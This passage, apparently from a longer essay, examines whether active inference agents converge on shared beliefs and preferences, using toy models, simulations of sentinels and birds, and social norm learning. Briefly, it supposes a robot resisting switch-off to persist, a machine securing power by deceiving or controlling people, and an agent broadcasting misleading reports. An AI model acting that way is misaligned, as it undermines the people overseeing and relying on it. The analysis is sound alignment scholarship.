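Such descriptions need not be unique either. A robot that trusts the labels and wants high water might press "open" about 74 times in 100, and a robot that gives the labels a 0.20 probability of being right and wants low water would press it equally often. An observer could not tell the two apart by how often they press the button, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

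This fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In a discrete model, A, B and D, together with the methods for inference and planning, determine how capable the agent is, while C determines what it uses that capability for. A designer can reverse C without changing anything else, so the robots are equally intelligent in Bostrom's sense despite their opposite preferences.

There are some limits. An agent can't prefer a state that its model can't represent, which resembles Bostrom's exception for very simple systems. Every agent that minimises G also puts some value on information, so these agents share one motive. That motive doesn't favour either button at the gate, because each robot with a single clue expects to gain 0.25 nats of information from either one. C is also separate from the rest of the model because people write these models that way. A large network that learned everything from data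 might not keep its beliefs and goals separate.

### The dark room

An old objection to the free energy principle shows how much depends on preferences. If living things try to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there? *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent book in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith revives this objection. He argues that staying in would smooth things out very effectively but has little appeal, which shows that perception and action have other purposes.

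The standard answer is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H[S], from their entropy given a particular generative model, H[S|m]. A dark room makes H[S] very low. But evolution and experience have given most animals models in which a long stay in a dark room is very improbable, so they would find it surprising and try to leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about people, and adds that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

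Suppose a person's C gives light a probability of 0.95 and darkness 0.05, and a bat's C gives the reverse. Inside the room it is certainly dark, and outside it is light or dark with equal probability. Both can always tell light from dark, so there is no ambiguity. Staying in then has a G of 3.00 for the person and 0.05 for the bat, while going out has a G of 0.83 for both, so the person leaves and the bat stays.

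This answers the objection well, but it does so by moving the explanation from the minimising of surprise to the contents of the model. Someone told only that an animal minimises free energy could not say whether it would stay in the dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* accepts something similar when it notes that the minimum of free energy differs between agents with and without preferences. An agent without preferences just comes to fit the facts. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* dismisses the objection on the ground that a model "may or may not specify darkened rooms as characteristic", and the same is true of flooded fields.

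### The reply from persistence

Defenders of the theory can answer that C is not really a free choice. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argue that if value means whatever optimal behaviour maximises, then explaining behaviour as maximising value is circular and leaves the origin of values unexplained. They replace rewards with prior beliefs about the states an agent should occupy, and trace those beliefs to self-organisation, the process by which a living thing keeps itself within a small range of states.

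A fish, for example, spends its life in water. A model that gave dry land a high probability would be a poor model of a fish, and a fish that acted on it would soon die. Learning adjusts an animal's priors during its life, and Friston, Adams and Montague suggest that natural selection may adjust them over generations, much as a statistician chooses between models. Da Costa and colleagues give a formal version in their synthesis on discrete state-spaces. A system that settles into a steady state will appear to make optimal decisions, and the loss it appears to minimise is the negative log evidence for its own model.

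The strongest version of this reply is that anyone can write down any C, but most of them could not belong to something that lasts, because a creature with a ruinous goal disappears along with its goal. Bostrom's thesis could then be true of possible agents and still mislead people about the agents they are likely to meet. A defender could add that a machine operating among people needs electricity, repairs and permission to keep running, and would lose all three if it harmed people. The machines that last would then be those that prefer states in which people are content with them.

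The derivation is in dispute. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) identifies problems in the original formulation and unacknowledged differences between it and newer ones. But if the derivation works, how much does persistence tell us about goals?

It does tell us something about organisms. All human bodies need food and water and must stay near the same temperature. But it leaves a lot open. A monk and a nightclub owner can both live to be ninety. The farmer and the shepherd would both survive whether the fields were flooded or dry. Bats and people have both lasted a long time, though they would choose differently about the dark room. Creatures that need the same things to persist may also fight over them when they are scarce.

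Some animals also act against their own persistence. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. Its lineage persists, but the free energy principle applies to the fish as well as the lineage, so someone has to decide whose persistence counts before using the argument to infer what the salmon wants.

Persistence narrows the goals of built systems even less, because an engineer can write a C unrelated to the machine's survival. A torpedo, for example, is built to blow itself up. The design persists because navies keep buying torpedoes, but we can only infer the navies' preferences from that. If an engineer tied a robot's preferences to its own persistence, the robot would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

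The argument that machines depend on people is better, but it holds only while that dependence lasts. It also does not favour helpfulness over other ways for a machine to keep running. Slot machines have stayed in use for more than a century by taking their users' money. A more capable machine might secure its electricity by serving, deceiving or controlling people.

The reply is also difficult to use as a prediction, because an observer finds a persisting thing's preferred states by looking at where it keeps returning. Any machine that behaved reliably for long enough would have preferred states, even if it reliably flooded other people's fields. Its preferences would not be arbitrary in this sense, but people would learn about them too late to object.

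### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, makes a more general complaint in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He thinks the idea that the cortex predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors is a real hypothesis, and probably true. But he considers the free energy principle a tautology that holds for anything that maintains itself, so nobody can learn from it whether a particular creature does one thing or another. He grants that some tautologies are useful, such as Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries. Physicists who tried to avoid that theorem would keep running into it. But he says he has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

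Byrnes's example is a thermostat, which can be said to "predict" a constant temperature and switch on the heater to make the prediction come true. If its spring is sticky, or if two thermostats must both trip before the heater comes on, engineers can easily work out what will happen by thinking about feedback. Byrnes doubts that anyone would do it by thinking about predictions. He also objects to using the same word for what a thermostat does and what a weather-forecasting computer does.

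Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, answers Byrnes point by point. He sees the principle as a framework for discussing agents whose design nobody knows yet, which could be useful in planning for future AI. His example is DishBrain, an experiment in which cultured neurons appeared to learn to play the video game Pong within five minutes. The experimenters based their feedback to the neurons on active inference. Leventov thinks the result would be hard to explain in other terms, though he says it should be possible. He also prefers active inference to reinforcement learning because it is more general and includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case.

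Leventov suggests treating active inference as a theory inspired by the free energy principle, not one that follows from it. On this view, the principle does not have to explain where preferences come from, and active inference assumes them. This is a sensible position, but it means giving up the reply from persistence.

In December 2024, after Leventov's reply, Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. He calls this "deeply incompatible" with the foundations of active inference. The objection is strong against the 2012 formulation, in which agents expect to move between states in ways that minimise cost and act to fulfil that expectation, but much weaker against discrete models, where forecasts and preferences are separate distributions. For example, a rice robot with one clue can prefer high water without expecting it. If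 someone presses "close", it predicts high water with probability only 0.26, but its preference distribution, C, still gives high water 0.9.

Defenders can give this answer only if they treat wanting as separate from forecasting. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes argues that a mind avoids wishful thinking by keeping its desires apart from its beliefs and updating them differently. The standard software for discrete models already treats C roughly this way. In the same comments, one of the theory's defenders proposes fitting a machine's preferences to a record of acceptable human choices. Byrnes thinks this would be hard because so much of what people do, such as brainstorming, is invisible.

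## Simulations of belief sharing: what converges and what goes wrong

The robots at the gate had the same world model from the start. Other agents may have to acquire a common model by interacting, and the white paper cites simulations to support its claim that they will. The earliest of these use a pair of birds.

### Two birds and one song

In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith (2015) give two birds a single model of the song that applies whoever is singing. Each bird then only has to work out where in the song they are. This avoids the regress that predicting another mind seems to lead to, where the first bird needs a model of the second's model of the first, and so on without end.

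The song comes from two Lorenz systems, the chaotic equations that also appeared in the dispute over Markov blankets. The slower system steers the other, which runs about ten times as fast and sets the pitch and volume. A listening bird infers the hidden states of both systems from the sound. To sing, a bird predicts the sensations it would have in its own voice box, and its reflexes move the muscles until those sensations occur. Models of this kind run in continuous time and have no separate list of preferences (C), so the bird's prediction that it will sing functions as its goal.

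A singing bird hears itself slightly late. In the first attempt at simulating this, the bird kept reacting to the mismatch between the sound it predicted and the sound it heard, and its song broke down into faint, high-pitched noise. Friston and Frith fixed this by dividing the weight the bird gives to its hearing by e² (about 7.4) while it sings. A bird therefore can't listen closely while it sings, so two birds have to take turns. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a textbook account in which turn-taking arises by itself, because a bird starts to sing only when it doesn't hear the song it predicts. In the 2015 simulations, however, the modellers set each turn at two seconds.

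The two simulated birds had identical equations but random starting points. When they were too far apart to hear each other, their songs diverged, because chaotic systems magnify small differences. When they were within earshot, their songs synchronized almost immediately. By the end of its first turn listening, a bird had inferred the same hidden states as the singer and could continue the song with new phrases. To measure the synchrony, Friston and Frith plotted one bird's estimates of the slow states against the other's. The points were scattered when the birds were apart and lay close to the line y = x when they could hear each other.

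They call this generalised synchrony, a state in which two coupled systems are related so that the state of one predicts the state of the other. Their historical example is Christiaan Huygens, who noticed in the seventeenth century that pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam synchronised through its tiny movements. The birds show a special case, identical synchrony, in which the states also match. Generalised synchrony does not require matching states. Huygens's clocks settled into swinging in opposite directions, but the position of one pendulum still predicted the position of the other. Generalised synchrony does not require common aims either. A good goalkeeper's dive is closely related to the striker's kick, even though each player is trying to defeat the other.

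Friston and Frith describe synchrony as an inevitable result of coupling two systems that try to predict each other. But they also write that their simulations worked only because both birds had the same generative model. The simulations therefore show that agents with the same model can use it to coordinate, but not how they would come to share one.

### Learning another bird's song

Friston and Frith (2015) took up that question in a companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*. They gave the birds different values of one parameter, θ, which sets how strongly the slow system steers the fast one. A higher θ produces a richer song. The first bird started at 0.5 and the second at 1, and their models were otherwise the same.

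After each exchange, a bird replaced its estimate of θ with the one that best explained what it had just heard. Each estimate had a precision of 64 (a standard deviation of 0.125), so the two birds' estimates began four standard deviations apart. Over 32 one-second exchanges, the estimates converged, with the first bird moving towards the richer song. The birds' hidden states synchronised as the estimates converged.

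Friston and Frith repeated the simulation with the birds out of earshot of each other, and both birds lost their songs. Each bird learned mostly while listening, and it now heard only silence, which is best explained by a θ near zero. Their warbles grew simpler and had stopped by about the sixteenth exchange. So the second bird, which had seemed to be the teacher, also depended on its pupil to keep its song.

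The birds did converge by learning, but they only had to adjust one number in a model they otherwise shared. Even so, Friston and Frith needed several tries to find a version that the birds could learn efficiently. They say the simulations illustrate what can happen but do not prove it.

The result also raises a problem for anyone hoping that machines will pick up people's goals in this way. A bird's predictions also drive its singing, so a change in θ altered both what it expected to hear and what it tried to sing. Its aim would have changed to fit whatever it experienced. The bird sang well when a good singer was nearby but gave up singing when it was alone.

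### Three sentinels pool what they see

The birds exchange sounds that don't describe the world. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*, which reviews the songbird work, describes a recent move towards models of communication in words. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) takes a step in that direction. It simulates three sentinels who sit back to back and watch for a predator. Each can see about a third of the horizon. A visitor circles them, and a sentinel can tell whether it is friend or foe only when it comes close.

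All three have the same model of how the visitor moves and what it looks like from each position. They also have the same words. In the first simulations, each word corresponds to exactly one state, such as one of nine locations. What a sentinel sends is a whole probability distribution, so the others learn how confident it is as well as what it believes. One round of exchange goes as follows:

1. Each sentinel uses its model of movement to predict where the visitor will be next.
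2. It receives a new view of its part of the horizon. At the same moment it broadcasts its prediction, with separate channels for the visitor's location, distance and friendliness. It does not broadcast where it is looking, because that is a fact about itself.
3. It hears the combined broadcast of the other two, but not its own.
4. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities it has heard to those from its own prediction and its own view. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. It then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.
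5. It turns its gaze towards the place where it expects to learn the most, and the next round begins.

To see the effect of step 4, suppose the horizon has only three parts. The first sentinel has just seen the visitor in part 1, and the other two have seen nothing in parts 2 and 3.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentinel's broadcast | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second sentinel's broadcast | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
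| Third sentinel's own belief | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Product of the three | 0.1620 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Third sentinel's new belief | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The third sentinel has seen nothing but an empty stretch of horizon, and it is now 95% sure where the visitor is.

Friston and colleagues ran the full version for eight steps, or about two seconds of simulated time, while the visitor walked clockwise. The first sentinel saw the visitor at once, the second at the third step, and the third at the fifth. When the sentinels could talk, the third had a precise belief about the visitor's location by the third step. When their words were made meaningless, it had no precise belief until the fifth step, when it saw the visitor itself. Talking also generally lowered the sentinels' variational free energy, though the first sentinel did slightly worse at one step, apparently because the others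 distracted it.

If the sentinels passed these numbers directly to each other, no Markov blanket would separate them, and by the theory's definition they would no longer be distinct agents. Friston and colleagues therefore have them communicate through words, which they receive as observations. But when every word corresponds to exactly one state, the result is mathematically the same as exchanging the numbers directly. The researchers compare the resulting consensus to a "hive mind", because each sentinel adopts the others' prior beliefs as well as their evidence.

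### How the sentinels learn a language

The next simulations remove the shared vocabulary. A "child" of the first sentinel sees and hears the same things as its parent but doesn't know what any word means. It keeps a tally of how often each word goes with each state, and every tally begins at 1. With nine words for nine locations, the child initially gives each word a probability of 1/9, or 0.11, at a given location. If it hears the same word there eight times, that word's probability rises to 9/17, or 0.53. Old tallies fade, so roughly the last 32 experiences count the most. The child also more readily accepts an update that makes the relation between words and states more informative.

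After 32 episodes of 16 steps each, the child had learned its parent's language almost completely. It then replaced its parent, and another sentinel received a child. By the fourth generation, when children had replaced all the original sentinels, the language had barely changed, apart from a little blurring in the words for distance and friendliness.

Finally, Friston and colleagues started all three sentinels with random, nearly uniform tallies and ran 512 episodes. By about the 128th, the sentinels had nearly identical languages, which differed from the one in the earlier runs. Small accidents can grow in such a group because if one sentinel uses a word slightly more often for some location, the others hear it used that way and begin to do the same. A pruning step then removes associations that the evidence does not support.

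In the new language, the sentinels had a separate word for each location except 5 and 6, which shared one. The location words carried about 2 nats of information, as expected. Nine distinct words for nine equally likely locations would carry ln 9, or 2.20 nats, and using one word for two of them reduces this to 2.04.

Communication also helped a sentinel learn to interpret what it saw. Friston and colleagues removed one sentinel's knowledge of what the visitor looks like from each position. This novice did as well as the others by about the 64th episode if it could hear them, but was still doing badly after 512 episodes if it couldn't.

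These results are impressive and support the white paper's expectation that agents can build up common parts of a model. However, the sentinels start with much in common. Those that invented a language already agreed on how many locations there are, how visitors move and which direction counts as location 1. They only had to agree on labels, which is unusually easy because nobody minds which label is chosen. Drivers in one country all keep to the same side of the road for a similar reason. Agreement is likely to be harder for the farmer and the shepherd, because they care whether the gate is open.

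The sentinels have no preferences of this kind. Friston and colleagues set the expected cost to zero in the language-learning runs, so the sentinels look around only to gain information. A sentinel that recognises a foe has no preference against the foe being there. Sentinels also broadcast their beliefs automatically, so they cannot keep quiet or lie, as the sheep robot at the gate had reason to. In their discussion, Friston and colleagues observe that people align with one another by sharing goals as well as ideas, but the simulations include nothing that corresponds to goals.

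### Counting the same evidence twice

A sentinel does not hear its own broadcasts, because it would otherwise count its own belief twice. But its belief can still come back to it through the others. In the first round, the third sentinel adopts what the first one reported. In the second round, the third sentinel broadcasts a belief that already includes that report, and the first sentinel treats that belief as new evidence.

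Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues at VERSES studied this problem in *Belief sharing* (2024). Their agents move around a network of locations and look for an object. An agent at the object's location sees it with probability 0.8, and an agent elsewhere falsely sees it with probability 0.2. All the agents have the same model and the same preferences, C, which favour seeing the object. Each agent combines its previous belief, its own latest observation and the other agent's whole belief. That belief already includes the other agent's prior, so if both began with the same prior, each now counts it twice.

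A small example shows how quickly this escalates. Before two agents search a house, someone tells them both that the object is in the kitchen with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the bedroom, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1 for the kitchen. The agents then stand in the hall, where they can see neither room, and repeatedly tell each other what they believe. Each multiplies its odds by the other's, so every exchange squares the odds. They rise to 2.25 after the first exchange and 5.06 after the second.

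| Exchanges | Probability of the kitchen, if agents send whole beliefs | Probability of the kitchen, if agents send only new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.60 |

After four exchanges, both are almost certain, although neither has looked anywhere. The robots at the gate avoided this because they told each other only what they had seen, and only once.

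Çatal and colleagues produced the same effect with two agents that began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. They restricted the agents' movement so that the agents could not collect more evidence about the object's location, but the agents still became more and more confident. Once such an echo chamber had formed, the agents usually stayed in it unless all of them changed their minds enough at the same time.

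In a second run, four agents began with a strong and mistaken belief that the object was at location 1. They were free to move, and each eventually went there, but they still could not rule the location out because what the others told them outweighed what they saw. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt. Suppose each agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that the object is there, or odds of 9 to 1. One agent looks there and sees nothing, which is four times as likely if the object is elsewhere. Based on this observation alone, it would lower its odds to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69, and a second such look would lower the probability to 0.36. But the other three agents each report odds of 9 to 1. The combined odds are 9 × ¼ × 9³, or about 1,640 to 1, so the agent becomes more confident that the object is at location 1 even though it saw nothing there.

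Agents can avoid these problems by sending only the evidence in their latest observation, without their prior beliefs. Çatal and colleagues call this likelihood sharing. An agent reports where it is and whether it can see the object, and the receiver works out what it would have concluded from the same view. When the two runs were repeated with this rule, the echo chamber and the self-doubt both disappeared.

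Çatal and colleagues also compared the methods over every combination of starting positions and object locations, with five repeats of each. Agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared whole beliefs. Both groups did better than agents that did not communicate and agents that moved at random. The researchers claim improved performance in their introduction, but this comparison doesn't show it, probably because the two failures require an unlucky starting belief, which the researchers had built into each run that showed them. Sharing likelihoods may matter more in long deployments, where agents have time to form mistaken beliefs on their own.

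Likelihood sharing also leaves an agent that joins late without the evidence the others gathered earlier. The agent could ask for their earlier observations, but the agents would then need to track which ones each had already counted. The white paper proposes that every message carry a record of its source, which would help, but a single label isn't enough for a belief that already combines evidence from several agents. Likelihood sharing also treats observations as independent, so if two agents have the same faulty camera, one fault will be counted as two pieces of evidence.

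Although these agents were honest, shared one model and wanted the same thing, they led each other into errors that any of them would have corrected alone. In an echo chamber, each agent can predict the others' messages very well, so low surprise about those messages doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about the world.

### Agents that choose whom to read

The agents in the search task hear from everyone, but people on a social network choose whom they hear from. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022) models a small Twitter-style network in which two ideas compete. Each agent assumes that exactly one idea is true, though neither is, because the ideas exist only in the agents' models. At every step, an agent posts a hashtag supporting one of the ideas and reads one neighbour's latest post. It then updates its beliefs about which idea is true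 and what that neighbour thinks.

The agents' models have the same form. All the agents assume that a neighbour who believes an idea will post the matching hashtag with probability 0.73, before any adjustment for bias. They also assume that the truth hardly ever changes. In the main experiments, 15 agents interacted for up to 100 steps, and Albarracin and colleagues ran each combination of settings 100 times.

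Albarracin and colleagues produce confirmation bias in active inference agents, even though agents that seek information might be expected to look for views that challenge their own. They do this by adding one assumption to A, the part of the model that links hidden states to observations. Each agent assumes that a neighbour with the correct belief posts more reliably than one with a mistaken belief. Because the agent rates its own view as probably correct, it expects to learn more from neighbours who agree with it.

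For example, suppose an agent gives idea 1 a probability of 0.80. It is 90% sure that one neighbour agrees with it and 90% sure that a second disagrees. It assumes that people with the correct belief post the matching hashtag 95 times in 100, and that others do so 73 times in 100. It expects to gain 0.14 nats of information from reading the first neighbour and 0.12 from reading the second, so it slightly prefers to read the first.

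Reading the expected post from the first neighbour raises the agent's belief in idea 1 from 0.80 to 0.84, and reading the expected post from the second lowers it to 0.75. If the agent reads the first neighbour five times and sees the same hashtag each time, its belief rises to about 0.94. The agent treats each repetition as new evidence, even though the neighbour may have learned nothing in the meantime. This can also produce the overconfidence that Çatal and colleagues found.

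Albarracin and colleagues varied four things:

| Parameter | What it controls | The effect they expected |
|---|---|---|
| γ, epistemic confirmation bias | How much more reliable an agent thinks the posts of people with the correct belief are | More polarisation, and more consensus too, since a whole group can agree with itself |
| ω, inverse social volatility | How firmly an agent thinks its neighbours hold their opinions | A low value sends agents back to check on neighbours they have not read lately, which works against polarisation |
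| η, habit learning rate | How much reading a neighbour once makes the agent likely to read it again | A high value makes echo chambers harder to escape |
| p, connection probability | How likely any two agents are to be neighbours | Dense networks reach consensus more often |

The first simulation tested one agent with two neighbours who posted opposite hashtags. A higher γ made the agent side with one neighbour and become very certain. When it thought its neighbours changed their minds easily, it remained less certain about which idea was true. Simulations of whole groups reportedly reproduced echo chambers, which habit made worse. Once agents were certain enough, their views became very difficult to change.

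Habit works through E, the part of the model left out of the milk example. If an agent begins with counts of 5, 2 and 1 for three neighbours, habit alone would make it read them with probabilities of 0.63, 0.25 and 0.13. Each time it reads a neighbour, it adds to that neighbour's count. It may start reading a neighbour because the posts seem informative, and it can keep reading them after they no longer are.

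The agents' C is flat, so they have no preference about what they read, including whether it agrees with them, and they post whichever hashtag matches their own belief. The echo chambers come from their beliefs about who is reliable, combined with habit. The simulation is a useful warning about networks of curious machines, because it shows that curiosity does not protect an agent that is wrong about where to find good information. However, the modellers built the bias into the agents' models, so the simulation shows that free energy minimisation is compatible with echo chambers, not that it causes them.

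### Which parts converged, and what happened to preferences

Each simulation made some part of the agents' models or beliefs converge, but the part differed from one to another.

| Simulation | The same from the start | What converged | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with the same model | The whole model | Beliefs about the current state of the song | No separate C; both predicted the same kind of song |
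| Birds with different songs | Everything except θ | θ, and then beliefs about the song | No separate C; θ also shaped what each bird sang |
| Sentinels with a language | The whole model | Beliefs about the visitor | None in play |
| Sentinels without a language | Everything except the meanings of words | The part of A that links words to states | None in play |
| Agents looking for an object | The whole model, including C | Beliefs about where the object is, sometimes mistaken ones | Identical and fixed |
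| Agents on a social network | The form of the model | Beliefs about the two ideas, across the network or within opposing camps | Flat and fixed |

No simulation gave two agents different preferences in C, and none let C change. The closest to an exception is the pair of birds with different songs, because a bird that learned a new θ also tried to sing differently. In discrete models, which separate C from forecasts, an agent can learn another's entire language without changing what it prefers. Agents' habits did change in the social network simulation, but those habits determined whom an agent read and did not affect which outcomes it preferred.

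A modeller could test the harder case by giving one sentinel preferences (C) that favour the predator's arrival and letting it choose what to broadcast. The others would still learn its words, and might keep believing its reports as long as those about harmless visitors were accurate.

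## Social norms as shared expectations

People's preferences, unlike those of the simulated agents, change with experience and often become more like those of the people around them. Someone who grows up where passengers line up for the bus usually comes to dislike queue-jumping, even when she loses nothing by it. If machines acquired preferences in the same way, they might pick up ours by working among us.

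In *Thinking through other minds*, Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2019) apply the free energy approach to this kind of learning. They argue that people absorb the habits, norms and expectations of their culture by taking part in its practices, which direct their attention and shape their behaviour. People thereby infer what others expect of the world and of anyone in a given situation. Veissière and colleagues consider these expectations the most important source of regularity that humans use to predict and organise behaviour.

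Four of the five authors set out the mathematics in a companion paper, *Regimes of Expectations* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2019). The title phrase refers to the expectations characteristic of a cultural group. People consult these expectations, mostly without noticing, when they ask what "one" (a typical member of the group) should do. This would explain why some people wait at a red light at four in the morning with nobody else around.

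### One queue, step by step

Suppose a woman moves from a town where passengers crowd round the bus door to one where they might queue. She can go to the door, which gets her onto the first bus 9 times in 10, or join the back of the line, which does so 5 times in 10. Going to the door draws protests 9 times in 10 if people here expect a queue, and 1 time in 10 if they don't. Joining the back never draws protests. Her prior preferences, C, assign a probability of 0.8 to catching the first bus and 0.95 to a morning without protests.

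She starts with a probability of 0.1 that people here expect a queue. Each time she sees someone walk to the back of the line, that observation is three times as likely if people expect a queue as if they don't.

| People she has seen join the back | Belief that people expect a queue | G of going to the door | G of joining the back | Probability of going to the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
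| 3 | 0.75 | 2.19 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 2.92 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The woman now expects a worse outcome if she departs from the norm, as the theory predicts, but C is the same in every row. She disliked protests before she arrived and has only learned what provokes them here.

Working out what strangers expect takes effort, and Constant and colleagues think people usually avoid it by relying on cues such as traffic lights. They call the pull of such a cue its deontic value, from the Greek for duty, and add it to the pull of information and of preferred outcomes. When someone sees a cue o, the probability of each policy π becomes

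ln P(π|o) = ln P(o|π) + ln P(π) + a constant

where ln P(π) is −G, again up to a constant, and P(o|π) is how often the cue goes with that policy. Say the woman has learned elsewhere that a painted lane is there 9 times in 10 when people queue and 1 time in 10 when they go to the door. A lane at her new stop then adds ln 9, or 2.20, in favour of queueing. It lowers her probability of going to the door from 0.54 to 0.12 on her first morning, which is as much as watching five people would do.

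The cues come from what people have done before. Constant and colleagues give each place a set of counts, α, and a cue's probability is its count divided by the total. Each passenger who stands in line adds to the count for a line, much as walkers wear a path across a lawn. At a new stop with one count for a line and one for a crowd, one more passenger in line raises the probability of a line from 0.50 to 0.67. At an old stop with a hundred of each, the same passenger raises it only to 0.502. So newcomers adapt to an old stop far more than they change it. Cues must be stable like this to have much influence. A traffic light, for example, would have little effect on people if any pedestrian could turn it green at will.

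Constant and colleagues describe deontic value as "invariant to contextual uncertainty or prior preferences", but also write that a cue has this value only as long as people act out the matching preference. The two claims are consistent if the people who created a cue had the preference and many of those who later obey it do not. For example, everyone in a town can queue even if many of them have no preference for queues.

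### What the experiments on conformity support

Constant and colleagues call their model "purely theoretical" and look to existing experiments for support. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people judged the size of simple shapes and sometimes went along with a group that was plainly wrong. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard then varied the kinds of influence at work and found two, the desire for the group's approval and the use of the group's answers as evidence. Later work found that people switched to the majority's answer only when they doubted their own ability and enough others had given that answer.

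This fits the model reasonably well, since an agent with imprecise beliefs has most to learn from others. But the two influences would affect a machine differently. A machine that treated people as reliable witnesses would update on their answers, as the sentinels did, whether or not it minded their disapproval. Approval would influence it only if it had a preference for approval. *Neurophysiological correlates of interpersonal discrepancy and social adjustment*, an experimental study of pairs making decisions together, reports that people move towards each other's choices even without instructions or rewards. That suggests the tendency comes easily to humans, who may have inherited part of it.

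The ultimatum game is better evidence that people hold norms as preferences. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and chimpanzees in similar experiments behave roughly like this. People often refuse offers far from an equal split, giving up money to punish unfairness. Constant and colleagues attribute these refusals to the cues and third parties that people have learned to rely on. The refusals show that people value fairness for more than the money it brings them, but they do not show how people came to value it.

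### Learning preferences by counting

Because C has the form of an expectation, an agent could learn it by keeping tallies, as the sentinels did to learn words. Whenever an outcome o occurs, the agent updates its count, c(o), by the rule

c(o) ← c(o) + 1

and then sets C(o) = c(o) / Σ c(o′), where the sum runs over all outcomes. In technical terms, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.

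*Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, tests agents that start without preferences in a small grid world containing a hole and a Frisbee. The agents learn preferences by accumulating counts, while their model of what each place looks like stays fixed. Some come to seek the Frisbee and others the hole. By the end of one trial, the agent strictly prefers to be in a hole at the fourth time step, and in another it strictly prefers to be at the goal. A basic reinforcement learner could develop neither preference without a reward function. The method therefore gives an agent something to pursue when nobody has specified its goals, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer the Frisbee to the hole.

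The agents in that experiment diverged. The theory's best case for convergence is a group of agents with the same experiences, which should make their expectations more alike. Suppose the woman arrives with a count of 1 for a line and 9 for a crowd, and a man from a town where people queue arrives with 9 for a line and 1 for a crowd. Passengers at the stop form a line on 9 mornings in 10.

| Mornings at the stop | Her preference for a line | His preference for a line | Gap |
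|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

They started with opposite preferences and ended with nearly identical ones, without anyone arguing, bargaining or giving an order. If people and machines lived in one world and learned C this way, their preferences should converge too. This would supply the step missing from the white paper's move from shared narratives to shared goals. Albarracin and colleagues similarly hope that dialogue will lead members of a group to share ways of appraising the social world, though they say only that this might happen.

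The argument leaves out that robots can become aligned with each other because one of them stops being aligned with its owner. Suppose that the rice robot at the gate starts with counts of 9 for high water and 1 for low, the sheep robot starts with the reverse, and the channel runs high on 9 days in 10. After 300 days, the rice robot's preference for high water is 0.90 and the sheep robot's is 0.87. They no longer conflict, but this is because the sheep robot now prefers to flood fields that the shepherd still wants dry.

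Counting also requires someone to decide first what to count. I have treated "a line" and "a crowd" as two outcomes, but a robot with a camera would hardly ever receive the same image twice. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that builders of artificial agents have rarely used preferences over observations, because high-dimensional observations are hard to match. Whoever groups the images decides which differences between mornings matter, such as whether a line with a wheelchair user stuck at the back counts as the same outcome as a line without one.

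### A shared norm and a good norm

The counting rule favours whatever is usual, and it does not distinguish queueing from racial segregation. In 1955, law and custom on the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, required Black passengers to give up their seats to white passengers when the front of the bus filled, and most did. A machine that learned its preferences on those buses would have come to prefer compliance, and it would have assigned very high surprise to Rosa Parks's refusal that December.

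In their commentary *The dark side of thinking through other minds*, Van de Cruys and Heylighen (2020) argue that the theory proposed by Veissière and his co-authors explains bad norms as readily as good ones. Their examples include genital mutilation, honour killings, suicide terrorism and, more mundanely, chronic stress under a ruthless rule of productivity. Part of the explanation is that sacred rules have no exceptions, which makes them easy to predict and gives everyone a simple way to explain what others do.

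Van de Cruys and Heylighen also describe what keeps such rules in place. A belief comes with auxiliary beliefs that people can blame when evidence contradicts it, and with customs about which evidence to seek. Both can help the belief last, as can the echo chambers described in the previous section. Practice often comes before belief. Someone who prays every day has a reason to stop doubting that anyone is listening, since the doubt would make her own behaviour hard to explain. Uncertain people, such as adolescents unsure who they are, attach most strongly to a group, and some cultures deliberately make members uncertain to increase their allegiance.

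Van de Cruys and Heylighen conclude from this that the individual is the wrong unit of analysis. A social system can behave like an organism that corrects deviations and lowers its own free energy, sometimes harming its members. They don't calculate anyone's free energy in their short commentary, so the claim that harmful rules raise the free energy of the people who follow them remains a conjecture.

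This depends on which preferences can change. If experience could rewrite all the preferences in C, a person who lived under a painful rule for long enough would come to prefer the pain, and the cost would disappear from the formula. The cost remains because some preferences, such as the one for a body temperature near 37°C, do not change. Human needs therefore limit how much a norm can change the people who follow it, a limit that would not apply to a machine that had learned all of C by counting.

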